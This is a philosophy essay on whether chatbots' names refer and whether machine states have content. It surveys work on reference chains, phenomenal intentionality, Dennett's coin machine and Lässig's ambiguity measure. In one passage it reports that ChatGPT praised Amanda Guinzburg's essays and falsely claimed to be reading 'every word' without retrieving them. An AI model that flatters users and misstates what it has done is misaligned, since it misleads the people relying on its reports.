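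A better objection is that Koch claims too much for the design. He says that models can't depart from the established use of a name, but a chatbot will call an aardvark "Napoleon" if a user asks it to. Koch could say that the chatbot has then started a new chain, but the design alone no longer explains what the name refers to.

Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, considers Koch's strategy needlessly controversial. A simpler approach drops the intention requirement. As Millière and Buckner explain, Jessica Pepp argues that mechanical repetition can pass a name on, citing children's speech and cases of involuntary reference. In the aardvark case, then, someone interferes with a process that otherwise requires no such intention. This seems right about how names are transmitted, though it means that very little is required to belong to the chain.

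*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that a chatbot's designers supply the missing intention. Its author shares a first name and an email account with his son. When their bank's computer sends a message to "Samuel", the name refers to only one of them, although nobody at the bank is thinking of either. It refers because the bank and its customers have set up a system in which such names do. Similarly, a thermostat that displays the temperature states a truth because people designed it to. The article argues that a chatbot's names refer too, because its designers built it to give true and relevant answers, whereas an accidental duplicate that had never been trained on human writing would say nothing true.

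The bank's programmers knew what the slot for a name was for. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, reply that nobody designs a chatbot's sentences this way, since no engineer decides that a certain answer should mention Aristotle. Lederman and Mahowald add that two teams might build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other to measure the probability of sentences. It would be odd if only the first team's model produced words that refer. Even if designers' intentions supply the reference, that reference is derived, like that of the numerals on a thermometer.

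### Which Aristotle?

"Aristotle owned a yacht" is true if it is about the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis, but presumably false if it is about the philosopher. So something has to determine which man the sentence is about. Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye think only the speaker's intentions can do this. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, they argue that an output has a literal meaning only if it is produced with certain intentions, and that language models lack these intentions.

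Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example is Sita, who sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they take her to have said something true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think she said something false, because she meant the animal. They allow that people sometimes defer to another speaker. If Sita instead overhears the sentence and repeats it without knowing which kind of bat it is about, the first speaker's intention determines what she has reported. But a chatbot that has learned from text about both Aristotles has no single speaker to defer to.

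They extend the argument to words that seem unambiguous. "Boot" means footwear in Canada but can mean part of a car in Britain, and any word could have had another meaning under other conventions. They conclude that a speaker's intentions must always help determine which conventions apply.

Stone and Stojnić present the dispute as three claims that can't all be true:

1. What chatbots write is meaningful.
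2. It is meaningful only if chatbots have communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots don't have communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first claim. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reject the third, because they think ChatGPT is a full linguistic agent with beliefs and desires. Stone and Stojnić reject the second, using evidence from human speech.

Suppose someone in a quiz wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but accidentally says "Rats belong to the family Felidae." They lose the point because their sentence means something false about rats, even though they didn't intend to say "rats" or to talk about rats. In standard psychological models of speech, the concept of a cat activates the entry for "cat" in a mental dictionary, and activation spreads to related entries. The most active entry is selected, and it may be the wrong one. Stone and Stojnić hold that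 the selected entry determines which word the speaker has produced, and that the word carries its conventional meaning.

This also explains Sita's mistake, because the entry for the animal won. Her case therefore doesn't favour intentions over selection, and the slip in the quiz favours selection.

Stone and Stojnić think language models select words in a comparable way. During training, a model's vectors for "racket" in sentences about tennis move in one direction, and its vectors for "racket" in sentences about noise move in another. When the model outputs "racket", the kind of state that led to the output determines which of the two words it has produced. Similarly, a state learned from text about Plato and Stagira could make the model's "Aristotle" the philosopher's name rather than the magnate's.

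Pronouns are harder because their reference changes with the occasion. In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's example, "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", "she" and "her" could each refer to either woman. They say that without intentions there would be no fact about which woman is meant. Stone and Stojnić answer that rules of language do more to fix reference than people assume. English speakers find it odd to say, "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." They hear "her" as a mistaken reference to Reagan, although Thatcher would make sense and the speaker obviously meant her. Stone and Stojnić infer that the parallel between the two clauses forces the pronoun to refer to Reagan.

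These examples show that a speaker's intentions can fail to determine what their words mean. They don't quite show that words could have meaning if their producer had never intended anything. Someone who makes a slip of the tongue means to speak English and nearly always picks the right word, so a defender of intentions can treat the slip as a failure in a system that exists because of intentions. But the speaker had no intention that fits the word "rats", and the defender has to explain why a general intention to speak English is necessary when the selection mechanism and the conventions seem to be enough to give the word its meaning.

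### Photocopiers and new names

If the chatbot's "Aristotle" does refer to Aristotle, that is less of an achievement than it sounds, because copies of a name refer too. Lederman and Mahowald develop the psychologist Alison Gopnik's idea that language models are a cultural technology, like libraries and printing presses. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the name refers to Shakespeare, and so does the name in every printed copy. Even if a loose page blows into a faulty photocopier, the name on the accidental copy refers to him. Lederman and Mahowald call the biographer's reference basic and the copies' reference derivative. They stipulate that only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce basic reference.

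Unlike a photocopier, which repeats whole sentences, a chatbot writes new ones. We can see how these could inherit their meaning by starting with a program that copies single words at random from a pile of books. If "Aristotle", "taught" and "Alexander" each make up one word in a thousand, the program will print them in this order about once in a billion ($1{,}000^3$) attempts. Lederman and Mahowald think that each word would refer or have a meaning, but that the three together wouldn't be a sentence, because they came out in that order only by luck.

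A program that copies a sentence and swaps the names might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This sentence is new and false, but it has a meaning because the program preserves the original's structure. A language model preserves something more general, which Lederman and Mahowald call intelligibility. Intelligible training text leads to intelligible output, and gibberish would presumably lead to gibberish. They conclude that even a model's entirely new sentences can have derivative meaning.

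New names are harder. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for them and state facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who belonged to the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had used it for him before.

A model can also name something it has just made. Suppose a chatbot draws a house out of typed characters, names the roof "Dorvik" and the window "Pelo", and then writes that Pelo is below Dorvik. This is true because the window is below the roof in the drawing. No chain of earlier speakers leads back to that roof, because the chatbot has only just drawn it.

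Lederman and Mahowald look for people whose intentions could supply the reference, and find problems with each group:

- Raters who gave the model feedback are unlikely to be the source, since models without such training can probably do the task too.
- The designers may have built the model for some other purpose.
- The user who wrote the prompt might not exist, because a random process could have produced the same request.
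- Readers can find a meaning in letters that the wind makes in sand, so their interpretation doesn't separate these letters from writing.

A simpler account would be that the model intends "Dorvik" to name the roof. Interpretivists hold that a system has intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald therefore count novel reference as some evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. Pepp suggests a basic ability to have a particular object in mind, which is less than a full intention.

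Stone and Stojnić doubt that new names need either. Suppose a friend plays the same game with another revolutionary, Paul Barras, in mind, but misremembers the history and gives a description that fits Robespierre. Stone and Stojnić think the friend's text is about Robespierre. Similarly, if a friend draws a cockerel and a frog and writes, "Ted is the rooster and Fred is the croaker", Ted is the cockerel even if the friend meant Ted to be the frog.

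The descriptions in these cases use old words, such as "rooster" and "Committee of Public Safety", which have their own chains. Kripke allowed that a description can fix the reference of a new name, so "Marion Starlight" could get its reference from words that already have theirs. "Dorvik" could get its reference from the word "roof" together with the drawing. Novel reference would then be derivative after all, though less directly than a photocopy's reference is.

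The chatbot's next response is more revealing. If someone asks it to remove Dorvik and it redraws the house without a roof, some state in the network must have linked the name to the roof. Millière and Buckner report that language models do this in some tasks by tagging a thing and its attributes with related vectors, which work like ID tags. If researchers swapped the tags for Dorvik and Pelo and the model then removed the window instead, they would have evidence that it uses this link. But that evidence would come from the experiment on the network's states, not from the fact that "Dorvik" refers.

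### Words with meaning and states with content

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that a chatbot's words may be meaningful even if the model has no mental states with content. Many philosophers judge whether a model's words are meaningful by asking whether the model meets the conditions for mental states to have content. Grindrod thinks this is a mistake because words and mental states need different theories. A word can depend for its meaning on a language that already exists.

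Grindrod supports this with two theories of language. Gareth Evans divided the people who use a name into producers, who know its bearer and can pass on information about him, and consumers, who rely on the producers. Grindrod thinks that a language model can be a consumer but not a producer. This matters little for Aristotle, because everyone who knew him died more than two thousand years ago and everyone alive today is a consumer. According to the second theory, which is Millikan's, words themselves have functions because people keep reproducing them for what they do. A chatbot that reproduces the word "Aristotle" can rely on a function the word already has.

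A chatbot could also produce a name that refers to Aristotle without having any state that is about him, as a printing press does. But the state that selects the philosopher's name in a language model does more than anything in a printing press, since it also affects what the model writes about logic and Alexander. Whether that state is about the man, his name or what people write about him depends on the same things as for the bridge feature. The chain behind the name is at most a route by which information about Aristotle could reach the model.

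Stone and Stojnić describe linguistic meaning as a low bar, and they think critics of chatbots should want chatbots to clear it. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to an agent. It praised them and told her that it was reading "every word", although it hadn't retrieved the text. Stone and Stojnić argue that we can call that claim false only if it means something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would deny that the claim is literally false, but they accept that people can acquire true beliefs from meaningless outputs, so presumably people can acquire false ones too.

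Stone and Stojnić also imagine three systems that could have produced Guinzburg's conversation. One relies on an evil demon with a human-like mind, another stitches together passages from a collection of texts, and the third is a neural network. Stone and Stojnić hold that the words mean the same thing in all three cases, which is plausible if a word's meaning comes from its history and the conventions of English. But the demon has thoughts about the essays and the stitching program has none, so we can't tell from what the words mean which of the two the network is more like.

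## Two systems that behave alike, only one of them conscious

Stone and Stojnić's demon and stitching program write the same words but work very differently inside. Suppose instead that engineers build a machine with the same causal organisation as Ava's brain, state for state. Matching processes of selection and learning shaped them both, and both grew up with the same dog. Both now say "The dog is outside" and go to let him in. But they are made of different materials, and only Ava has conscious experiences. Is the machine's state about the dog?

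Some philosophers think this case is impossible, because anything organised like Ava would also be conscious. But anyone who thinks consciousness depends on what a brain is made of can accept that the case is possible. Causal theories, teleosemantics, structural correspondence theories and conceptual role semantics all assign the same content to Ava's state and the machine's, since the two share everything that determines content on those theories. If only Ava's state is about the dog, all these theories are incomplete.

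### Intentionality from experience

Defenders of phenomenal intentionality think that what they leave out is experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) distinguishes three versions of the view:

- **Weak:** Some states are about things simply because of what it is like to be in them.
- **Moderate:** All other intentional states depend at least partly on states of this kind.
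- **Strong:** There are no other intentional states.

The weak version allows the machine's state to be about the dog. Most defenders hold the moderate version, while Angela Mendelovici and a few others hold the strong one. These are claims about actual states, so a defender could allow that an imaginary machine has some other kind of intentionality. But if someone built the machine, a defender of the moderate version would have to deny that its state was about the dog, or find a conscious state that its being about the dog depended on.

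Searle argued for a version of this view in the early 1990s. He started from the fact that we always think of a thing in some particular way. The evening star and the morning star are both Venus, but Ava can believe that the evening star is bright without believing that the morning star is. Searle calls this feature of a thought its aspectual shape. A simplified version of his argument runs:

1. Every intentional state has an aspectual shape.
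2. Only conscious states, and dispositions to have conscious states, have aspectual shapes.
3. Therefore every intentional state is either conscious or a disposition to have conscious states.

Searle calls the conclusion the connection principle. The premise about consciousness is the doubtful one. The machine has one state that makes it look west at dusk and another that makes it look east before dawn, and it may not have connected the two. These seem to be different ways of representing Venus, and we can describe them without mentioning experience. Searle holds that no such facts about causes and effects could determine an aspectual shape. Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, object that his only argument is that he can't think of anything except potential consciousness that would distinguish original intentionality from an imitation.

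Horgan and Tienson (2002) argue more directly from what experience is like. Suppose you seem to see a picture hanging crooked, and another creature has always had experiences exactly like yours, but you know nothing else about it. It might be a brain in a vat. Its experience, like yours, is accurate only if there is a crooked picture in front of it. Horgan and Tienson conclude that the experience itself determines what would make it accurate, whatever causes it.

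This is plausible for perception. However, they allow that in another sense you and your duplicate have different accuracy conditions, because you may be looking at different pictures. So experience alone doesn't determine which picture you see, just as a mental image doesn't determine whether it is of Judy or her twin Trudy. For Ava's thought to be about *her* dog rather than a lookalike, it must be connected to that dog, and the machine has this connection too.

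### Rabbits and quaddition

Defenders of phenomenal intentionality often argue that only experience can make content determinate. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also a collection of attached rabbit parts. Any state caused by rabbits is also caused by attached rabbit parts, and no reward could favour one content over the other. So causes and learning alone do not seem to determine which of the two Ava is thinking about.

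Saul Kripke's example of the same problem concerns addition. Define a function called "quus" as follows:

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both less than } 57\\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If Ava has only ever added numbers below 57, all her answers fit both plus and quus. For 68 and 57, plus gives 125 and quus gives 5. We could ask her for this sum, but then we could define another function that differs from plus only for numbers larger than any she will ever consider. Her brain is finite, so what makes it true that she means plus?

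Horgan and Tienson answer that thinking about rabbits feels different from thinking about attached rabbit parts. Such a difference need not come from the inner sound of the words. The sentence "Visiting relatives can be boring" sounds the same whether it is about relatives who visit or about going to visit them, but hearing it one way feels different from hearing it the other way. People also have conscious thoughts without words. Someone talking about philosophy while doing woodwork may reach for a tool in a cupboard, aware that it is there, without saying so even silently.

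These examples support the claim that understanding affects experience, but they don't establish that experience makes the content determinate, because someone who hears the sentence differently will also draw different conclusions from it. Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, doubt that experience determines any content outside perception. The addition case is especially hard for Horgan and Tienson, since it isn't clear how a momentary feeling could settle the right answer for infinitely many sums.

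According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accepting the argument also leads to dualism, the view that consciousness is something over and above the physical. If all the physical facts leave open whether Ava means plus, but her experience settles it, then the physical facts don't settle what her experience is like. A physicalist who thinks that content is determinate must therefore suppose that some physical facts determine it, and may then ask why the machine couldn't have the same ones.

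### Beliefs in dreamless sleep

Ava still believes that grass is green while she is in a dreamless sleep. If all intentionality comes from experience, how can this belief be about grass? Defenders of phenomenal intentionality have given several answers, which have different consequences for the machine.

| Philosopher | What makes an unconscious belief about grass | Ava's belief while asleep | The machine's state |
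|---|---|---|---|
| Searle | It is a disposition to have conscious thoughts about grass | About grass | Not about grass |
| Horgan and Tienson | It has the right functional connections to conscious states | About grass | Not about grass |
| Uriah Kriegel | An ideal rational interpreter, who is conscious, would interpret it that way | About grass | Possibly about grass |
| Mendelovici | Nothing does | Not about grass | Not about grass |

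Mendelovici's answer is consistent, but it is hard to believe that Ava's beliefs stop being about anything whenever she isn't thinking of them. Searle avoids this result, but he makes content depend on experiences that Ava isn't having. Suppose she walks round a wet patch of grass while thinking about dinner. An unconscious belief guides her feet, and the machine's corresponding state guides its feet in the same way. On Searle's view, only hers is about the grass, because only hers could lead to a conscious thought.

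Kriegel's account leaves more room for the machine to have content. If an ideal interpreter can give Ava's unconscious states their content, it isn't obvious why the interpreter couldn't do the same for a machine that behaves just as she does. The machine's content would then depend on a possible conscious mind outside it, as would the content of Ava's unconscious beliefs.

Searle wanted the connection principle to change how cognitive science explains the mind, since scientists often attribute rule-following or inference to brain processes that nobody could become conscious of. Block replied in *Consciousness and accessibility* that few cognitive scientists care whether we call such processes mental. They could stop calling them mental and keep their explanations.

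### Measuring ambiguity

If the structure of a network could make its content determinate, the main argument for phenomenal intentionality would be much less convincing. In *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, Lässig (2025) tried to measure how far structure can determine content. He starts from the idea that a conscious state can't be ambiguous the way a computer file can. The same string of bits might be a picture or a piece of music, depending on the program that opens it, but an experience of a red square couldn't also be an experience of a green triangle.

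Lässig defines ambiguity as the uncertainty that remains about the interpretation $I$ once we know the representation $R$:

$$H(I \mid R) = -\sum_{r,i} p(r,i)\,\log_2 p(i \mid r)$$

If a unit in a network is equally likely to stand for any of the ten digits, its ambiguity is $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits. If only one interpretation is possible, its ambiguity is 0.

His networks recognise handwritten digits. Each has 784 inputs, one for each pixel, followed by two layers of 50 units and ten output units, one for each digit. He made 1,000 untrained networks, 1,000 with standard training, and 1,000 with dropout, a method that randomly switches off some units (here 20 per cent of those in the middle layers) during training. He then tested whether he could work out which digit an output unit stood for without knowing its position:

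1. For each pair of output units, he calculated how similar their incoming weights were.
2. He averaged these similarities over five networks whose units he had labelled.
3. He took ten other networks and shuffled their output units.
4. For each of these, he tried all $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ ways of assigning digits to units and chose the one that best matched the average.

Guessing would get 10 per cent of the digits right. Lässig also trained a second network to identify the digits from the same similarities:

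| Training | Correct by matching | Correct by the second network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 10% |
| Standard | 38% | about 25% |
| Dropout | 100% | about 75% |

The remaining ambiguity is therefore 0 bits for the dropout networks and at most about 2.92 bits for the standard ones. Both groups recognise digits almost equally well, so systems that behave alike can differ in how much can be learned from their structure about what their units stand for. The number of units also matters. With only two, matching does no better than chance, because the similarity between them is the same in both directions.

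In another test, the second network estimated how far each input's pixel was from the centre of the image. Its estimates accounted for 84 per cent of the variation in distance for the standard networks and 70 per cent for the dropout networks, so dropout doesn't always make a network less ambiguous.

One could object that Lässig needed labelled networks to interpret the others, so the labels came from him. He replies that his method finds structure that is already in the networks, unlike a file format, which people agree on. He is right about the structure, but as with other comparisons between networks, a match doesn't determine what the structure is about.

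An ambiguity of 0 also means only that one of the ten interpretations Lässig considered remains. He acknowledges that his figures depend on context, such as knowing that the networks classify digits. He could also determine from the structure whether a network had learned from digits or pictures of clothes, with 99.8 per cent accuracy for dropout networks. But as with the spring and the circuit, any other source of exactly the same training data would have produced the same weights. We can't use the measure to determine which source the units are about, or whether a unit stands for the number three or the written numeral.

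Lässig doesn't claim that any of these networks is conscious. He treats low ambiguity as necessary for consciousness but probably not sufficient. Ava and the machine would get the same score because they have the same structure. If that score were 0 for every possible interpretation, experience wouldn't be needed to make content determinate.

### A coin machine in Panama

In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) denies that content has to be so determinate. His example is the device that accepts quarters (25-cent coins) in an American drinks machine. When someone inserts a quarter, the device goes into a state that Dennett calls Q. Some worthless metal discs also cause Q, and we call these cases mistakes only because the people who built and use the device want it to detect quarters.

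Now suppose someone moves the device to Panama. Panama's quarter-balboas from 1966 to 1984 have the same weight, size and material as American quarters, so they also cause Q. In Panama, accepting a quarter-balboa is correct and accepting an American quarter is a mistake, although nothing inside the device has changed. If the local drinks company chose the device because it could detect quarter-balboas, Dennett thinks even the first one it accepts is a correct detection. If the device arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, although people may soon put it to use.

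Few philosophers would object to this account of a coin machine, but Dennett thinks the same is true of people. Suppose we take a man called Jones to a planet with schmorses, which look just like horses but belong to a different species. When he sees one, does he wrongly believe that it is a horse, or correctly believe that it is a schmorse? Searle, Fodor and Dretske hold that there is a fact about what Jones believes, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett holds that if both interpretations work equally well, there is nothing further to discover. Jones's experience doesn't settle the question, because a schmorse looks to him exactly as a horse would.

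To support this, Dennett asks you to imagine sleeping in a capsule until the year 2401. You put the capsule inside a robot that must protect it for centuries. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger, make plans and perhaps form alliances with other robots. Dennett then argues:

1. If everything that people design has only derived intentionality, so does the robot, however intelligent it is.
2. Natural selection designed us, in effect, to preserve our genes, much as you designed the robot to preserve you.
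3. So our intentionality is derived too.

Natural selection has no intentions that could settle what a brain circuit means. Many animals, for example, have circuits that respond to left-right symmetry. In nature, most things with this symmetry are other animals facing the viewer, so the circuit might mean "someone is looking at you", "predator", or "predator, rival or mate". We can ask what the circuit does for the animal, but if that leaves several answers, Dennett thinks no deeper fact makes one of them right.

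The argument shows that the robot's origin in design isn't enough to distinguish it from us. But "derived" changes meaning during the argument. The coin machine's content depends on what people want from the machine, whereas content that comes from natural selection doesn't depend on what anyone wants, so a teleosemanticist can still call the evolved content original. Dennett's point about indeterminacy is harder to answer, as the competing accounts of the frog's state show. On his view, Ava and the machine that behaves like her have the same beliefs, because any interpretation that explains and predicts one works equally well for the other.

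### Literal beliefs and explanatory glosses

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) consider an imaginary network called SmartCredit, which gives a mortgage applicant called Lucie a credit score of 550. Her bank rejects her application as a result. Lucie wants to know what makes the number an assessment of her creditworthiness. She can't find the answer in the network's weights, and the same program could have learned to predict people's favourite films if it had trained on different data.

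Cappelen and Dever look for the answer in the network's causal history and its relations to the world, as many philosophers do for human words. But they think existing theories rely too much on features specific to humans, so they try to generalize those theories. They also set consciousness aside. If they are right, a lack of experience is no reason to deny that SmartCredit's number has content. But SmartCredit learned to match scores that human assessors had given, so the number may represent creditworthiness or only what an assessor would say.

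*Going Whole Hog* (2025) goes much further and defends the view that ChatGPT literally has beliefs and desires. Stone and Stojnić explain that the argument is holistic, because observers make sense of a chatbot by attributing many attitudes and abilities to it together. For example, if it answers a question, it seems to know the answer, and if it knows the answer, it has a belief.

This gives us a reason to take such descriptions seriously, since they often help us predict what a chatbot will do. But something can answer questions in some sense without knowing anything, as a web page of frequently asked questions does. If we mean "answers" in a sense that requires knowledge, we first have to show that the chatbot answers questions in that sense. Ava's machine is a much better candidate for having beliefs, because treating it as having them would explain everything it does, not just its conversation.

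Egan, who treats talk of springs or boards as an informal gloss, agrees that descriptions in terms of content are useful. On her view, a computational theory of vision explains how we see by specifying:

- the mathematical function that a mechanism computes,
- the steps and physical states by which it does so, and
- the environment in which computing that function helps the animal.

When scientists say that a state represents an edge or a fly, they add a gloss that connects the mathematics with the ability they wanted to explain. Different purposes can justify different glosses, so the same state in a frog can be said to represent "small dark moving thing" or "food".

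For Egan, these descriptions don't compete, and the same glosses would suit both Ava and the machine. But a scientist who gives a gloss must already have thoughts about flies and food. If those thoughts get their content only from another person's gloss, a regress follows. Egan could avoid it by applying her account only to the states that computational theories describe, but she would still have to explain the scientist's thoughts. Dennett avoids the regress differently, because he requires only that someone *could* successfully interpret the scientist, not that anyone does.

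### Answering for a mistake

Suppose the dog is asleep under the table. When Ava finds out, she takes back what she said, and we can ask her why she didn't look. On a normative view of content, the most important requirement is that a thinker be answerable for getting things wrong.

Tortoreto (2026), in *Dynamic Derived Intentionality in Large Language Models*, argues that language models aren't answerable in this way. He gives them an intermediate status because, unlike words on a page, they use meanings flexibly and in new contexts, but they don't own those meanings. In his view, training on human feedback only adjusts the models to standards that belong to others. He compares their states with people's implicit beliefs, which are also spread across many connections, learned from statistics and hard to inspect. Since people are answerable for such beliefs, he concludes that neither the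 kind of vehicle nor consciousness explains why people are answerable and models aren't.

Tortoreto thinks that a system with a different architecture could become answerable. Ava's machine seems to qualify, since it admits mistakes, gives reasons, keeps promises and changes its mind just as she does. Someone might object that blaming a machine that feels nothing is pointless, but that would make answerability depend on consciousness, contrary to Tortoreto's view.

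The frog is a problem for the normative view because many scientists and philosophers think its visual state can be wrong, even though we can't ask it to justify snapping at a pellet. Answerability is more convincing as a condition for judgements and assertions than for all content.

Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, argues that even a conscious language model might not mean anything by its words. He imagines someone who copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without knowing what they mean. The copier is conscious and acts on purpose, but the signs have meaning only for people who can read them. Krzanowski concludes that consciousness isn't enough for meaning, which also requires commitments that can be correct or incorrect for the system itself.

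The example shows that a conscious being can produce signs it doesn't understand. So even if a chatbot were conscious, it might not mean what it writes, because its experiences might have nothing to do with dogs or Aristotle. The example doesn't show that a conscious being could have no states with content, because the copier sees the shapes and could be wrong about them. Horgan and Tienson would say that the copier's experience of the shapes is already about something.

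### Does it matter what the machine is made of?

In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Google DeepMind researcher Lerchner (2026) argues that a computer can't become conscious just by running the right program, and that without experience it has no concepts either. He starts with how we describe a computer. Voltage varies continuously, and engineers decide to treat a whole range of voltages as the symbol 1. Lerchner calls this step alphabetization and says it requires a mapmaker, a conscious being that already has concepts and assigns symbols to them.

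He supports this with a device that steps through a series of voltages. One person could read the series as a melody, another as the same melody backwards, and a third as stock-market prices. Nothing in the voltages favours any of these. Lerchner infers that a computation exists only relative to a mapmaker, so consciousness must come before computation and can't be a product of it.

Lerchner applies the same reasoning to concepts. A learning program may group many red things together and find a point in its vector space that represents their average. He argues that this point isn't a concept of red unless an experience of red underlies it. In his view, adding cameras and arms doesn't change this, just as connecting a weather simulation to real thermometers doesn't turn it into the atmosphere. He accepts that cameras and arms can link a robot's symbols to things in the world, but denies that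 the robot therefore experiences any meaning.

Like Searle's example of symbols that could be about chess or the stock market, this one leaves out the machine's causal organisation. Engineers choose the labels 0 and 1, but they don't choose whether two voltages have the same effect on the next part of the circuit. Lerchner allows that physical systems can settle into distinct stable states, but he insists that grouping them into symbols requires a mapmaker. If so, a scientist who describes Ava's neurons as firing or not firing is also a mapmaker, but that doesn't make Ava's thoughts depend on the scientist.

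Lerchner would answer that Ava's experience comes from the physical makeup of her brain and body, not from any description of them. That may be true, but it assumes an account of consciousness that his argument about symbols doesn't establish. His claim about red likewise includes experience in the definition of a concept, a definition that anyone who thinks the machine has concepts will reject.

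*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) argues that if consciousness depends on a system's internal causal organisation, then a machine that really has this organisation is conscious. It says that critics who disagree, such as Lerchner, must identify what else is necessary, for example a certain chemistry or electromagnetic field, and explain why. The argument doesn't show that consciousness depends on causal organisation, or that any ordinary computer has the right kind.

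Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, trace Lerchner's main ideas to earlier writers, including Searle, and add that they think the missing element is metabolism, which gives rise to significance. A living thing must continually rebuild itself or die, so hunger and pain matter to it. Nothing matters in this way to a robot whose parts and goals come from engineers.

Bishop and Nasuto cite a robot controlled by living rat neurons grown on an array of electrodes. The neurons received signals from the robot's sensors and sent commands back, but the system showed no sign of understanding or of being an agent. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that the metabolism of a whole organism matters, not just living tissue. But a small culture of neurons also differs from a rat's brain in many other ways, including size and organisation, so the experiment doesn't show that the difference in metabolism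 explains the result.

Bishop and Nasuto consider the reply that computation is a real property of physical mechanisms, not just a description of them. They answer that if two different devices perform the same computation, it must be an abstract property they share, and someone still has to decide which devices count as performing it. However, a natural heart and a mechanical one also share an abstract property, being a pump, and both really move blood. Having a dog in mind could be like pumping, which devices made of different materials can do, or like photosynthesis, which a simulation doesn't carry out.

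Metabolism may explain why anything matters to an animal, but it doesn't settle whether the frog's state is about food or about small dark moving things. Plants also have a metabolism and a stake in surviving, so they would have thoughts if that were enough.

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, defends the opposite view, that manipulating symbols can be enough for meaning wherever we can specify which outputs are correct. If Searle's rulebook can answer any multiplication question in Chinese, it can't just list the answers. A list for all numbers below 1,000 needs a million entries, and one for all numbers below 10,000 needs a hundred million, whereas the rules for long multiplication stay the same length. Choi measures this difference by

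$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{\log N}{C},$$

where $N$ is the number of independent outputs a system can produce and $C$ is the length of its description. A system knows a subject, in his sense, if $N$ can grow without limit while $C$ stays the same.

This is a useful way to distinguish a system that has learned a method from one that has stored answers, and it doesn't depend on what either is made of. But someone could write a short set of rules for quus too. A system with those rules counts as having a general method under Choi's definition, and we can describe it as either wrong about addition or right about quus. To choose between these descriptions, we already need to know which function the system is supposed to compute.
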